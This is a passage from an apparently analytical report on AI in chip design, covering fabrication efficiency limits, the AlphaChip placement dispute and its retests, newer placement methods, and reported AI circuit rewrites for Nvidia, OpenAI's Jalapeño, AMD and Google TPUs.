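One standard deviation on this estimate is a factor of about five, so there is roughly a two-thirds chance that the ceiling lies between 40 and 1,000 times the H100's efficiency. Ho and colleagues also note that the efficiency of graphics processors has doubled about every 2.7 years. At that rate, the 207-fold gain needed to reach the ceiling would take about 21 years.

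Two years later, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) of Forethought used the same CMOS estimate in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, rounding it down to the hundredfold improvement they expect from the current kind of chip. They also give a much higher figure based on Landauer's limit, which allows at most 3 × 10^20 bit erasures per joule. They assume that an operation on 8-bit numbers erases about 10 bits, which gives 3 × 10^19 operations per joule, about three million times what they take as today's level. Reaching that would need a different kind of hardware. The CMOS estimate leaves out analogue, optical and reversible computing, as well as chips that calculate inside their memory.

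Chips still cost more than the electricity to run them. In 2023, an H100 sold for about $30,000, and the electricity to run it at full power for five years cost about $3,000. For now, buyers care more about the price and supply of chips than about their energy use.

### Scarce wafers, packaging and memory

The economic argument is that even a perfect design needs a factory with spare capacity. In January 2026, Wong and colleagues reported that customers couldn't get enough advanced logic or memory chips, that chipmakers couldn't build capacity fast enough, and that the supply of factory equipment might soon become the limit. Lapedus reports that TSMC is likely to buy nearly half of ASML's standard EUV machines in 2027.

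An AI processor also needs memory and packaging. TSMC's CoWoS technology joins logic chips and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) into one package. The largest packages it makes today are 5.5 times the size of a full exposure field, or about 4,700 square millimetres. TSMC plans a version for 2028 that is 14 times the size of the field, with room for about 10 large logic chips and 20 memory stacks. The number of such packages that the industry can build is

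packages = the smallest of (logic chips ÷ 10, memory stacks ÷ 20, packaging capacity).

Suppose each package needs 10 logic chips and 20 memory stacks, and there is plenty of packaging capacity. With 1,000 logic chips and 1,600 memory stacks, the industry can build only 80 packages before memory runs out. If AI shrinks the logic chip so that the same wafers yield 1,200, the total is still 80. With 2,400 memory stacks, the smaller chip would raise the total from 100 packages to 120. A smaller logic chip is therefore more valuable when wafers are scarce than when memory or packaging is. In either case, a better design could still get more computation out of each package.

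### How far today's designs fall short

Fabrication limits matter to AI-driven design only if today's designs are already close to them, and none of the figures above measures how close they are. Ho and colleagues' figures for the H100 suggest that the gap could be large. The chip has 80 billion transistors, or about 148,000 for each 16-bit operation it completes per clock cycle. Ho and colleagues assume that at least a third of these, or about 49,000, serve that operation, which is roughly ten times the 4,800 or so that a bare 16-bit multiplier needs.

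Many of the extra transistors do necessary work, such as delivering data and controlling the calculation, and others allow the chip to run many kinds of program, so a better designer couldn't necessarily remove nine transistors out of ten. But the number of transistors that switch for each operation depends partly on design, and Ho and colleagues include possible savings there in their 207-fold estimate. Their estimate therefore doesn't measure how much more improvement could come from fabrication alone.

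The case for a fabrication limit depends on how close engineers and conventional software already come to the best design that a process allows. If their designs are within a few percent of it, AI can add little until the next process arrives. But if their designs use twice as much energy as necessary, AI could deliver gains equal to several years of manufacturing progress using existing factories.

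## The case that the gains are overstated, and the AlphaChip dispute

Some specialists in chip layout think AI has not come close to the limit set by fabrication. They argue that many published gains come from comparing a new AI method with an outdated or badly configured program, and that older methods, when set up properly, often perform better than the AI.

AlphaChip is the main test of this argument. Google published the method in *Nature* in 2021. Its best-known critics are Igor Markov, a former professor at the University of Michigan, Andrew Kahng of the University of California San Diego, and Patrick Madden of Binghamton University. Neither side is neutral. Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software, when he published his critique. Kahng's group wrote RePlAce, one of the programs that Google said AlphaChip had beaten. Goldie and Mirhoseini's company, Ricursive Intelligence,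 relies heavily on AlphaChip's reputation.

### How AlphaChip places blocks

AlphaChip first turns a block of a chip into a graph. The nodes are the macros, the block's input and output ports, and groups of standard cells, and edges connect nodes that share wires. A neural network takes the graph as input and learns how the components relate. Grouping the cells keeps the graph small. Google's one public example, a 7 nm version of the open-source processor core Ariane, has 133 macros and 83,000 standard cells, which form 799 groups (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023, *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*).

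The program then divides the chip area into a coarse grid and places the macros one at a time, each at the centre of a grid cell. After the last macro, a separate routine positions the groups of standard cells as if springs connected them. Only then does the program score the layout:

cost = wirelength + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion.

Wirelength is a scaled version of HPWL, density measures how crowded the fullest areas are, and congestion estimates how many wires need the same space. Cheng and colleagues chose these weights partly on advice from Google engineers. One AlphaChip layout of Ariane scored 0.092, 0.509 and 0.829 on the three terms, for a total cost of 0.761. The cost does not measure timing or power. The reward is the negative of the cost, so the network learns to make choices that lower the cost. Commercial software then places the individual cells and routes the wires.

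Google's researchers consider pre-training, in which the network is trained on other blocks before it works on a new one, the main advantage of the method. For the *Nature* paper, they pre-trained it on 20 TPU blocks for 48 hours. In *That Chip Has Sailed*, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) write that a network without pre-training took 48 hours to approach the quality on Ariane that a pre-trained one reached in six. For each new TPU, Google pre-trains AlphaChip on blocks from earlier generations, such as memory controllers, according to Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*.

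### What Google reports

The *Nature* paper claimed that AlphaChip took less than six hours to produce layouts "superior or comparable" to those of human experts in power, performance and area. It gave these results for five TPU blocks. It also claimed that AlphaChip beat RePlAce and simulated annealing, which makes repeated small changes to a single layout.

Google had also run a blind comparison on 20 TPU blocks in May 2020. For each block, the engineer responsible ranked anonymous layouts by their final measurements, and a panel of seven experts reviewed the rankings. Goldie and colleagues say that AlphaChip came first most often, followed by the human experts and then by two leading commercial programs. It beat one commercial program on 13 blocks and lost on 4, and it beat the other on 15 and lost on 1, with ties on the rest. The test was well designed because the judges assessed final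 results without knowing which method had produced them. However, Google did not publish the measurements, and the commercial licences forbid public comparisons.

The use of AlphaChip in real chips has grown. Google taped out 10 AlphaChip layouts in the TPU v5e in 2020, 15 in the TPU v5p in 2021 and 25 in Trillium in 2022. It also adopted seven in its Axion processor. Goldie and colleagues say that AlphaChip covered a larger share of the blocks in each TPU generation. Google DeepMind measures AlphaChip's growing lead over human layouts in average wirelength, which doesn't show how much power or time the layouts saved. MediaTek, a large chip designer, has extended AlphaChip for its own products.

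Google's engineers had good reason to reject bad layouts, so the growing use of AlphaChip is evidence that its layouts were at least good enough. It is weaker evidence that no other program could have matched them.

### Tests against stronger baselines

The first serious challenge came from a second team at Google. In 2022, Bae and colleagues wrote *Stronger Baselines*, which Google did not allow them to publish but which Markov (2024) describes in *Reevaluating Google’s Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*. The annealing program in the *Nature* paper could swap, shift or mirror macros. Bae's team gave it two more kinds of move, a better starting layout and the same computing resources as AlphaChip.

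On 17 public circuits and 20 TPU blocks, the improved annealing usually found better layouts than AlphaChip in less time. AlphaChip's wirelength was around 20% worse on the public circuits. On one of them it was 44.1, 60% more than RePlAce's 27.5. Markov blames the coarse grid, which forced small macros apart and lengthened the wires between them.

Goldie and colleagues dispute this study. They say an internal committee found the study's conclusions unsupported, and that they gave the committee scripts with which AlphaChip beat the improved annealing. They also point out that Markov co-wrote the study and did not disclose this in his critique. Outsiders can't settle the disagreement about the TPU blocks, because neither team could release them.

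Kahng's group then tested AlphaChip in public and presented the results at the chip-layout conference ISPD in 2023. Google had released most of its code but supplied two key parts only as compiled programs, which the group had to reverse-engineer. The group compared AlphaChip with annealing, human layouts and a commercial program from Cadence on three open-source designs, using 45 nm and 12 nm technology. According to Markov, Cadence's program gave the best results, followed by annealing, then AlphaChip. On one design, AlphaChip took 32 hours, annealing 12.5 hours and Cadence's program 3 minutes.

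Communications of the ACM's *Updates Spark Uproar* reports a longer comparison that Madden made from the same group's results. He compared the average wirelength of several programs over 18 chips. Annealing used 17% more wire than RePlAce, and AlphaChip used 35% more. The comparison covers only wirelength, and AlphaChip was run without pre-training.

Markov's paper is a meta-analysis that cross-checks the two studies and adds no experiments. Some of his objections need no new data. The *Nature* paper did not report how many macros each TPU block had or how long the human designers had worked, and it left the final chip measurements out of its comparison with annealing. He also alleges misreporting and selective use of results, which Goldie and colleagues deny. *Nature* investigated, published an addendum by Google's researchers in September 2024 and removed the warning it had attached to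 the paper.

Markov suggests that Google may have used AlphaChip on unimportant blocks out of loyalty to its own technology. Goldie and colleagues call this absurd, since the TPU is a multi-billion-dollar project. They say it took them a long time to persuade the TPU team to use AlphaChip's layouts, even after it was beating the experts on the team's own measures. Even if loyalty played no part in the team's choice, that choice would not show how AlphaChip compares with the latest commercial software.

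### Google's reply and the retest

In November 2024, Goldie and colleagues replied with four main objections to the 2023 test. Kahng's group has since repeated its experiments with changes to meet each one. (Cheng and colleagues first posted their study in 2023, but the new experiments date from 2025.)

| Google's objection | Test in 2023 | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| No pre-training | Trained from scratch | Also used the model that Google had pre-trained on 20 TPU blocks |
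| Too little computing power | 26 programs collecting experience and 8 graphics processors, against 512 and 16 in *Nature* | 256 programs and 8 graphics processors |
| Training stopped too early | 200 rounds | Up to 400 rounds, with restarts when a run failed |
| Outdated test chips | 45 nm and 12 nm | 7 nm as well |

The retest supports Google's claim that pre-training, which the 2023 test left out, matters, at least for large designs. On BlackParrot, a four-core processor with 220 macros, the pre-trained model used 31% less wire at 45 nm than the same program trained from scratch. On an enlarged Ariane with 532 macros, training from scratch failed, while the pre-trained model produced a usable layout. But pre-training saved no time on the ordinary Ariane, although Google's researchers had reported that training from scratch took five times as long.

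Even with pre-training, AlphaChip usually lost to annealing and human experts in tests by Cheng and colleagues, who tried three designs in three technologies and measured each layout after commercial software had finished the routing. Annealing needed less wire than AlphaChip in seven of the nine cases, though AlphaChip had better timing in more than half. Human experts beat AlphaChip on the final measurements in five of the six cases with large designs. AlphaChip did better on the smaller Ariane design, where it used 14% less wire than the human expert at 7 nm, but the human layout had better timing.

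The next table gives the results for MemPool Group, the largest design, with 324 macros and more than 2.5 million standard cells. The results use ASAP7, the academic 7 nm kit. Total negative slack adds up how late the signals are, so closer to zero is better.

| Method | AlphaChip's cost | Routed wire (metres) | Power (mW) | Total negative slack (ns) | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 1.06 | 27.2 | 1,402 | −629 | 113 |
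| Simulated annealing | 1.14 | 26.9 | 1,402 | −941 | 10 |
| RePlAce | 1.59 | 26.2 | 1,387 | −820 | 0.6 |
| Cadence's program | 1.54 | 23.3 | 1,343 | −225 | 1.1 |
| Human expert | 1.61 | 24.6 | 1,354 | −193 | under 12 |

AlphaChip has the lowest cost in this table, which is what its training rewarded. But the layouts from Cadence's program and the human expert make better chips, with less wire, less power and better timing, despite their much higher costs. More training or computing power would only have pushed AlphaChip further towards a low cost.

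Cheng and colleagues tested this link on 30 AlphaChip layouts of Ariane, all with fairly low costs. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures put the layouts in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The cost had a correlation of 0.40 with routed wirelength, 0.32 with power and 0.09 with total negative slack. In a random pair of these layouts, the one with the lower cost therefore has shorter wires about 70% of the time, but better timing only about 55% of the time. Goldie and colleagues had already replied to a similar finding in 2023, saying that machine learning often works with a loosely related target, as when language models learn to predict the next word. That is true, but such a weak correlation with timing makes it hard to credit AlphaChip with improving it.

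Timing results also vary a lot by chance. In nine runs of AlphaChip on the same design, total negative slack ranged from −60 to −355 nanoseconds, even though the runs shared random seeds in groups of three. In ten annealing runs, it ranged from −37 to −141 nanoseconds. A timing gain on five TPU blocks could easily be luck unless Google repeated the runs, which is one of Markov's complaints about the *Nature* paper.

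AlphaChip uses far more computing time than the alternatives. For BlackParrot at 45 nm, Cheng and colleagues calculate about 21,500 processor-hours for the pre-trained AlphaChip, 900 for annealing and 2.6 for Cadence's program, counting one graphics processor as ten ordinary ones, as the *Nature* paper did. At the cloud prices they quote, AlphaChip would cost about $2,100 to run and annealing about $36. Neither sum matters much to a company designing a TPU, but the time might, because engineers rerun placement whenever the design changes.

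### What remains unresolved

The retest largely answers the objections about computing power and early stopping. It still used half as many collecting programs and graphics processors as Google did, but Cheng and colleagues cite a paper by Google researchers to argue that more collecting programs only speed up training. They also checked their setup on Google's public Ariane example, where their pre-trained run reached a cost of 0.761, better than the 0.787 they calculate from Google's published results. On this design, annealing needed 14% less wire than AlphaChip, and Cadence's program needed 21% less.

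One of the critics' objections has also weakened. Before grouping the standard cells, Google had used a rough layout from commercial software, a step that the *Nature* paper did not mention. The 2023 test found that the rough layout improved wirelength by up to 10%, and critics suspected that AlphaChip depended on it. Goldie and colleagues reported that leaving it out made no real difference on one TPU block. The retest, which used a different version of Ariane than the 2023 test, also found little difference.

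The objection about test chips is harder to settle. The 7 nm results with full measurements use ASAP7, a design kit for chips that no factory can make. Google's public Ariane example comes from a real 7 nm process but lacks the timing data for a complete layout, so Cheng and colleagues could measure only its wirelength. Goldie and colleagues argue that layouts below 10 nm become congested sooner, which could change which method performs best. Nobody outside Google can check this claim on the TPU blocks.

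The retest differs most from Google's own use of AlphaChip in its pre-training. Google's public model was pre-trained on 20 TPU blocks, and the retest applied it to very different designs. Inside Google, AlphaChip is pre-trained on earlier versions of the chips it will work on. Markov cites a 2022 paper in which Google researchers found that pre-training on earlier versions of the same circuit improved the results slightly, whereas pre-training on a variety of TPU blocks only saved time. AlphaChip could therefore be useful to Google, which redesigns similar blocks every generation, and still perform worse than annealing on an unfamiliar chip. Both sides' main results would then be correct, but testing this would require several generations of the same TPU block.

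The retest also used the method as Google published it in 2021. Google now recommends a newer program, DREAMPlace, for positioning the groups of cells, so a current version might do better. Cheng and colleagues left DREAMPlace out because they wanted to test the original claims.

As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no published study from outside Google that had reproduced the *Nature* results. Google says a separate internal team reproduced them before the code's release. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, told Communications of the ACM that people cannot call the claims wrong, but that Google could have published results on public benchmarks. Some of the critics' data is not public either. Goldie and colleagues say they asked Kahng's group more than ten times for the netlists behind its 2023 results and did not get them. The group's 12 nm results use a foundry's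 confidential data, so the group publishes them as ratios. Google could also publish ratios for the TPU blocks, with annealing and current commercial software as baselines.

### Placement methods in 2026

The best recent work on AI placement starts from weaknesses that the AlphaChip dispute exposed. In *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?*, Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026), at Nanjing University and Huawei, argue that earlier systems fall short of experts because their rewards mostly measure wirelength. Experts also consider goals that are hard to put into a formula, such as avoiding awkward gaps between macros.

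They therefore try to learn the reward from finished layouts. They start with 50 layouts of one circuit that a human expert helped to make, and pretend that the expert placed the macros one by one. At each step, a second neural network learns to score the expert's position higher than other legal positions. That score then becomes the reward for an ordinary reinforcement-learning program.

On the circuit that supplied the layouts, their better version for routing needed 122 metres of wire. MaskPlace, an earlier reinforcement-learning system, needed 139 metres, and the expert needed 108. Their version's total negative slack was 45% lower than MaskPlace's, but the expert's was lower still. On Ariane, MaskPlace used 6% less wire than the expert but had 36% more total negative slack, so wirelength can be misleading.

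On seven circuits that the program had not seen, the routed wires were on average 15% shorter than DREAMPlace's and 8% shorter than those of two reinforcement-learning systems. Chen and colleagues also measured congestion and timing, but not power, and they did not compare these circuits with annealing, a commercial placement program or human layouts. The results show that a better reward helps reinforcement learning, but they do not yet show that it matches an expert. On an unfamiliar circuit, the learned reward picked out the expert's position only 38% of the time, compared with 78% on the circuit it had trained on.

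Other researchers have replaced reinforcement learning with evolutionary search. *Coarse-to-Fine Macro Placement via Evolutionary Search and Critical Macro Tuning* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes C2FPlace, a program that starts with 20 layouts. It repeatedly picks five at random, copies the best of them, removes a random set of macros from the copy and puts each one back where it adds the least wire. The new layout replaces the worst of the 20 if it is better. The program moves many macros at a time early on and fewer later, and finally shifts some macros off the coarse grid. That last step, which addresses one of Markov's objections to AlphaChip, reduced wirelength by only 0.3% on average.

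On eight circuits from a 2005 contest, C2FPlace needed about 18% less wire than both RollPlace, the tree-search method by Zhou and colleagues, and EGPlace, another evolutionary method. The comparison covers only HPWL and takes its baseline figures from earlier papers. Its results table lists the 2021 AlphaChip method with 5 times as much wire as C2FPlace on one circuit and 12 times on another. In Kahng's retest, AlphaChip never needed much more than twice as much wire as the best program, even without pre-training. Such a weak baseline makes any new method look good, although the two tests differ because the 2005 contest results count only the wires between macros.

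Progress on these circuits has still been fast. On one of them, the HPWL of the leading AI methods fell from 75 with MaskPlace in 2022 to 47 with EfficientPlace in 2024 and 29 with C2FPlace. Some of this progress was AI methods catching up with conventional software. On another circuit, C2FPlace cut MaskPlace's HPWL from 88 to 43, but DREAMPlace, a conventional program, had already reached 37.

Liu and colleagues also measured timing and power after placing the standard cells of five small circuits, the largest with about 12,000 cells. They compared C2FPlace with three other search methods. C2FPlace had the shortest wires on all five circuits and the best average rank for timing. On one circuit, though, it used 16% more power than EGPlace even though its wires were 60% shorter. Neither 2026 study compared its method with a commercial placement program, the kind of tool that had beaten AlphaChip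 most clearly.

### Circuits with a known best layout

Comparing programs shows which is better, but all of them could produce layouts far from the best possible. In the early 2000s, Jason Cong's group at the University of California, Los Angeles, got around this by starting with a perfect layout and constructing artificial circuits to fit it.

The method starts with cells of equal size that fill a grid. The researchers then add connections only between close neighbours, so that each connection is as short as it could ever be. Two cells side by side have an HPWL of 1, measured between their centres, and four cells in a square have an HPWL of 2. A circuit with 1,000 connections of the first kind and 500 of the second has a total of

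1,000 × 1 + 500 × 2 = 2,000.

To test a placement program, researchers construct a layout in which every connection is as short as possible, so no other layout can use less wire. They then delete the positions and give the program only the list of connections. If the shortest possible wirelength is 2,000 and the program's layout has a wirelength of 3,000, a third of its wire is unnecessary. The leading programs of the time often used at least 50% more wire than necessary, so they had much more room for improvement than comparisons between them had suggested.

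These circuits are simpler than real ones, which have some long connections and macros of many sizes. Adding long connections makes the test more realistic, but then the original layout may no longer be the best. The test also measures only wirelength, so it can't show how much a better layout would improve power use or speed.

Cheng and colleagues use a related test that works with a real design. They combine several copies of Ariane into one larger circuit. A program could simply repeat its layout of a single copy, so the larger circuit should need no more wire per copy. They calculate

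α(k) = HPWL of k copies ÷ (k × HPWL of one copy) − 1.

A positive α means the program wastes more wire on the larger circuit. With four copies, α was 3.7% for AlphaChip, 6.4% for annealing and 2.8% for the human layout. RePlAce's was −2.2%, so its layout of a single copy must have used at least slightly more wire than necessary.

A program with a low α can still produce layouts that are far from the best, because it can waste the same share of wire at every size. With two copies, AlphaChip's α was zero, yet its layout had 24% more wire than the one from Cadence's program. The human layout of a single Ariane had 25% more wire than Cadence's, so human experts can leave considerable room for improvement even on a small, well-known design. It is unknown how much Cadence's own layouts could be improved.

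Shortening a layout's wires cuts its power use by a much smaller percentage than its wire length. The largest difference in the retest was on BlackParrot at 12 nm, where Cadence's layout had 34% less wire than AlphaChip's but used only 5% less power. Each of TSMC's main new processes since N5 has cut power by about 30%. Better macro placement alone would therefore probably save less power than a single new process, even if today's layouts have far more wire than they need.

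## What AI has gained on chips in production

Tests of AI placement mostly use public circuits. A chip that a company is about to sell is a harder test, because its engineers have already spent months optimising it. The fabrication process is also fixed, so any saving must come from the design. Nvidia, Google, OpenAI and AMD have all reported savings on such chips, mostly from rewriting a circuit's logic, a step that comes before placement.

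The companies measured nearly all of these savings themselves, typically by comparing two versions of a circuit in design software. Testing a finished chip can confirm that the AI's version works, but not how much the AI saved, because no company manufactures a second chip with the old circuit just to measure the difference.

### How AI redesigns an adder

AI processors contain many copies of a few arithmetic circuits, so a smaller adder or multiplier saves area in every copy. One source of such savings is PrefixRL, Nvidia's reinforcement-learning system for designing adders.

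An adder has to work out which positions receive a carry. Each position of the two numbers a and b gives two signals:

g = a AND b (the position creates a carry itself)

p = a XOR b (the position passes on a carry that reaches it).

The circuit can combine two neighbouring groups of positions into one larger group:

G = G_left OR (P_left AND G_right)

P = P_left AND P_right.

The larger group creates a carry if its left part does, or if its right part does and the left part passes it on. The circuit can combine neighbouring groups in any order and get the same answer, and each order gives a different adder.

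In a four-bit adder, 3:0 means the group from position 3 down to position 0. The adder needs the groups 1:0, 2:0 and 3:0. The table shows two ways to build them.

| Stage | Ripple-carry adder | With one extra group |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1:0 | 1:0 and 3:2 |
| Second | 2:0, from 2 and 1:0 | 2:0, from 2 and 1:0, and 3:0, from 3:2 and 1:0 |
| Third | 3:0, from 3 and 2:0 | (finished) |

The second adder performs four combinations instead of three, so it is larger, but it finishes in two stages instead of three.

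PrefixRL edits the tree of groups one step at a time. Adding the group 3:2 to the ripple-carry adder is one step, and a 64-bit adder has 1,953 places where the program can add or delete a group. If a group lacks an input it needs, the software adds that input automatically, so every design is a correct adder and the program only has to improve its area and delay. Roy and colleagues trained the program with 15 weightings of area and delay to get adders ranging from small and slow to large and fast.

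At equal delay, PrefixRL's 64-bit adders used 12 to 20% less area than the best earlier designs over a middle range of speeds, and up to 30.2% less at one fast setting. The earlier designs included a strong set of 1,100 adders by Ma and colleagues. However, Ma's group developed them with a different cell library, whereas PrefixRL was trained on the library and software that Roy and colleagues used for the test.

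Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, says PrefixRL achieves a 25% saving on a 64-bit adder compared with industry-standard software, according to *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips*. He describes PrefixRL as a tool for the arithmetic circuits in Nvidia's graphics processors, but the published measurements all come from synthesis software.

Two simplifications also limit the result. Roy and colleagues did not optimise power, because simulating it for every design would have taken too long. They also assumed that all the input bits arrive at the same time. Inside a multiplier, the bits arrive at different times, so the best adder there may have a different shape.

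### Nvidia's standard cells

Nvidia also uses AI to lay out the standard cells from which it builds all its logic. Each new process has new design rules, so the company has to redraw 2,500 to 3,000 cells. Its NVCell system first uses a genetic algorithm to propose layouts for a cell. These usually break some design rules, for example by putting two wires too close together. A reinforcement-learning program then corrects the layout step by step. Its training rewards each violation removed and slightly penalizes each step, so it learns to fix layouts in few steps.

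Dally says this work used to take eight engineers about 10 months, and that NVCell now does it overnight on one graphics processor. He says the cells match or beat human-designed ones in area, power and delay. That saves a lot of labour, but cells that "match or beat" human designs might barely improve the chip itself. The main benefit may be that Nvidia can adopt a new process sooner.

### What OpenAI's models changed in Jalapeño

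The most detailed account of language models used in designing a commercial chip covers Jalapeño, OpenAI's first processor, which runs AI models but does not train them. OpenAI began using its o3-mini model on the design in early 2025.

In November 2026, OpenAI described the circuits that its models had rewritten. In the vector unit, which performs the same operation on many numbers at once, the models changed adders, multipliers, circuits that convert between number formats, circuits that combine many values into one, and the unit for special functions. In the matrix unit, which multiplies matrices, they changed adders, multipliers, and circuits for dot products (sums of products).

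Part of the saving came from moving the boundaries between clock cycles. A calculation that takes two cycles needs storage for the half-finished result. If the logic is fast enough to fit into one cycle, that storage is unnecessary. One redesigned multiplier took one cycle instead of two and used about 15% less cell area. An adder also shrank by about 15% but still took two cycles. Elsewhere, the models found hardware that two calculations could share.

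OpenAI had already given some figures at the Hot Chips conference in August. Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon* has the fullest list. The table shows the August figures beside the November ones, although the two sets may describe different multipliers and adders.

| Part of the chip | August 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplier | 56% better (16-bit numbers) | about 15% less cell area, one cycle instead of two |
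| Adder | 10% better (32-bit accumulator) | about 15% less cell area |
| Dot-product circuit | 21% better (4-bit numbers) | no figure |
| Matrix unit | 10% less area | about 10% less standard-cell area |
| Vector unit | 8% less area | about 13% less standard-cell area |

The two multiplier figures could describe the same circuit, although they look contradictory. The August figure is for PPA, and OpenAI has not explained how it combined power, performance and area. If it multiplied area by the number of cycles, the November multiplier would score 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.425 of the original, an improvement of 57.5%. This formula is only a guess, but it shows how a circuit that is 15% smaller could be reported as an improvement of more than 50%.

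The two figures for the matrix unit agree. Those for the vector unit may differ because OpenAI counted different things. The November figure covers only standard cells, but a vector unit also contains memory for the numbers it is processing. If standard cells filled 62% of the unit, a 13% saving in cells would make the whole unit 8% smaller. The matrix unit is mostly arithmetic, so its two figures would be nearly the same. The November figure may instead include changes from a later version of the chip. OpenAI has not said which explanation is right.

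ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) describes the comparison as against a human baseline. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, call that baseline the "initial blocks", which suggests an early version rather than the best the engineers could have done. They also note that OpenAI did not state the voltage and temperature it assumed. These assumptions matter because a circuit that must stay fast at a low voltage needs larger cells.

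In October 2025, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said human experts had confirmed that the improvements were possible but would have needed about a month to find them, according to Exame's *IA da OpenAI encurta semanas de trabalho humano para horas*. By his account, the models found savings that the engineers could have found themselves, and found them early enough to include in the chip.

### Checking that a rewritten circuit is correct

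Unlike PrefixRL, a language model can write a circuit that gives wrong answers. The usual safeguard is an equivalence check, in which software tries to prove mathematically that the old and new circuits give the same outputs for every input. The check is harder when the new circuit takes one cycle instead of two, because the software must match results that appear at different times.

OpenAI describes this kind of check for its later work with AMD, in which its model used Synopsys software to verify each rewrite. For Jalapeño, OpenAI mentions verification in more general terms and says the changes were "silicon proven" when engineers tested the first chips. That is good evidence that the circuits work, but the 13% and 10% savings are still the team's own estimates.

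### Nine months or sixteen

OpenAI (2026) announced in June that the Jalapeño chip had gone from initial design to tape-out in nine months, and that this was probably the fastest development of any advanced chip of its kind. Shan and colleagues count about 16 months, starting in mid-2024, when the first team members were hired.

Both can be right because they start from different points. According to ServeTheHome's report from Hot Chips, the nine months began with the first RTL code. Tape-out was in November 2025, so engineers must have started writing RTL in about February 2025. That fits OpenAI's statement that it began using o3-mini in early 2025.

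| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | Hiring and early design work begin |
| Late 2024 | Architecture concept |
| About February 2025 | First RTL code |
| November 2025 | Tape-out |
| June 2026 | Engineering samples run AI models in the laboratory |
| August 2026 | A revised version is in the factory |
| End of 2026 | OpenAI plans the first deployment |
| Late 2027 | Factories deliver most of the planned output |

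Designing such a chip from scratch usually takes 18 to 24 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor*. Nine months would be at most half of that, but 16 months would be only slightly shorter. It is unclear which starting point the usual figure is measured from, so the time saved is uncertain. In any case, the nine months are only about a fifth of the three and a half years from the first hiring to most of the output.

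AI was only one reason for the speed. OpenAI did the core design, and Broadcom contributed expertise in connectivity and other areas, according to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026). Broadcom also did much of the work of turning the design into silicon. It reuses its own logic from one customer's chip to the next, which also shortens development, according to Tom's Hardware. Celestica, a manufacturer of electronic systems, helped with the boards and racks.

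OpenAI's engineers also wrote hardware in XLS, a language that made late changes easier, and kept making major changes until the day they froze the RTL. Human architects remained responsible for the chip's overall structure, including the pairing of each group of cores with its own slice of memory. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) credits AI with exploring ways to implement the design and with shortening the cycle of changing, measuring and checking it. Nobody has published an estimate of how long the project would have taken without AI.

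### AMD's processors

Jalapeño was a new design by a company that had never made a chip. AMD has designed processors for decades, so its circuits should be a much stronger baseline. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its model had rewritten the SystemVerilog code for blocks of AMD's flagship graphics processor, improving power, performance and area (PPA) by up to 14% over versions that AMD had already heavily optimised. OpenAI also said that AMD had verified single-digit percentage gains on important blocks of its next flagship CPU.

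AMD has sent a design with some of the graphics changes for manufacturing and kept others for future versions. Because a tape-out is expensive, AMD probably trusts the changes it included. Asianet Newsable's *Why Is AMD Stock Rising Overnight?* reports that AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, also publicly praised the results. But no measurements from a finished AMD chip have confirmed the gains, and the two companies have not named the blocks or given an average gain.

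The meaning of "14% in PPA" depends on the formula, which OpenAI has not published. If the score multiplies power, delay and area, an improvement of 5% in each would be enough:

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.86.

If speed and area stayed the same, the 14% could instead be a reduction in power use, which would be worth much more to a data centre.

OpenAI says the work achieved roughly a year of progress in less than five months. Brockman called it "an additional year", which suggests that AMD's design is now about a year ahead of where it would otherwise have been. Neither version includes a calculation. To check the claim, we would need to know how much AMD's engineers usually improve these blocks in a year on the same process, and whether they also made the usual improvement during those five months.

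The power saving TSMC expects between N2 and A14 works out at up to 11% a year. At that rate, a 14% saving across a whole chip would roughly equal a little over a year of manufacturing progress, and a 5% saving about five months. OpenAI's figure is the best result on individual blocks, so the saving for the whole chip is probably smaller.

Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA* reports that the press could not establish which models OpenAI used or whether it had adapted them for the job. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to publicise the results, because it is developing a chip-design model, GPT-Synopsys, with Synopsys, and the two companies will share the revenue.

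### Google's circuit and Synopsys's customers

Google's AlphaEvolve is an evolutionary search in which language models propose the changes. In 2025, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had rewritten the Verilog code of an arithmetic circuit in the TPU's matrix unit to remove bits the circuit did not need. Google's engineers checked the change and included it in an upcoming TPU.

The saving Google attributed to AlphaEvolve is limited evidence, because Google gave no figure for it and acknowledged that its synthesis software had independently found the same improvement. The final chip would probably have been no larger without AlphaEvolve. Other RTL-level results could have the same problem, so a fair comparison has to let conventional software finish optimising the designs with and without the AI's changes.

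Tom's Hardware's *AI is starting to out-design chip engineers in narrow areas* describes how researchers at Berkeley used AlphaEvolve for a different problem. Their system, ArchAgent, designs rules for which data a processor should discard when its fast memory is full. In two days, it found a rule that let a processor complete 5.3% more instructions per clock cycle than the best earlier rule, on records of Google's multi-core workloads. On a standard single-core test that researchers had worked on for years, it took 18 days to gain 0.9%. These results don't come from a production chip, but they show that gains can be much smaller when people have already studied a problem thoroughly.

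Borivoje Nikolić, one of the researchers, suggests that commercial designs might still have room for improvement because engineers moving a circuit to a new process tend to assume that its old structure is still close to the best one. A search program can start without that assumption.

Synopsys's DSO.ai has been used far more widely, with more than 100 production tape-outs. Synopsys reports that the tool made engineers more than three times as productive and cut power by up to 25% for customers including STMicroelectronics and SK hynix. The number of tape-outs is good evidence that chip companies find it useful. The power figure is much harder to interpret, because it is a vendor's best case and the baseline is unclear. The tool's advantage also depends on how carefully engineers had already tuned their layout software.

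### From a block to a whole chip

A saving in one block makes less difference to the chip as a whole:

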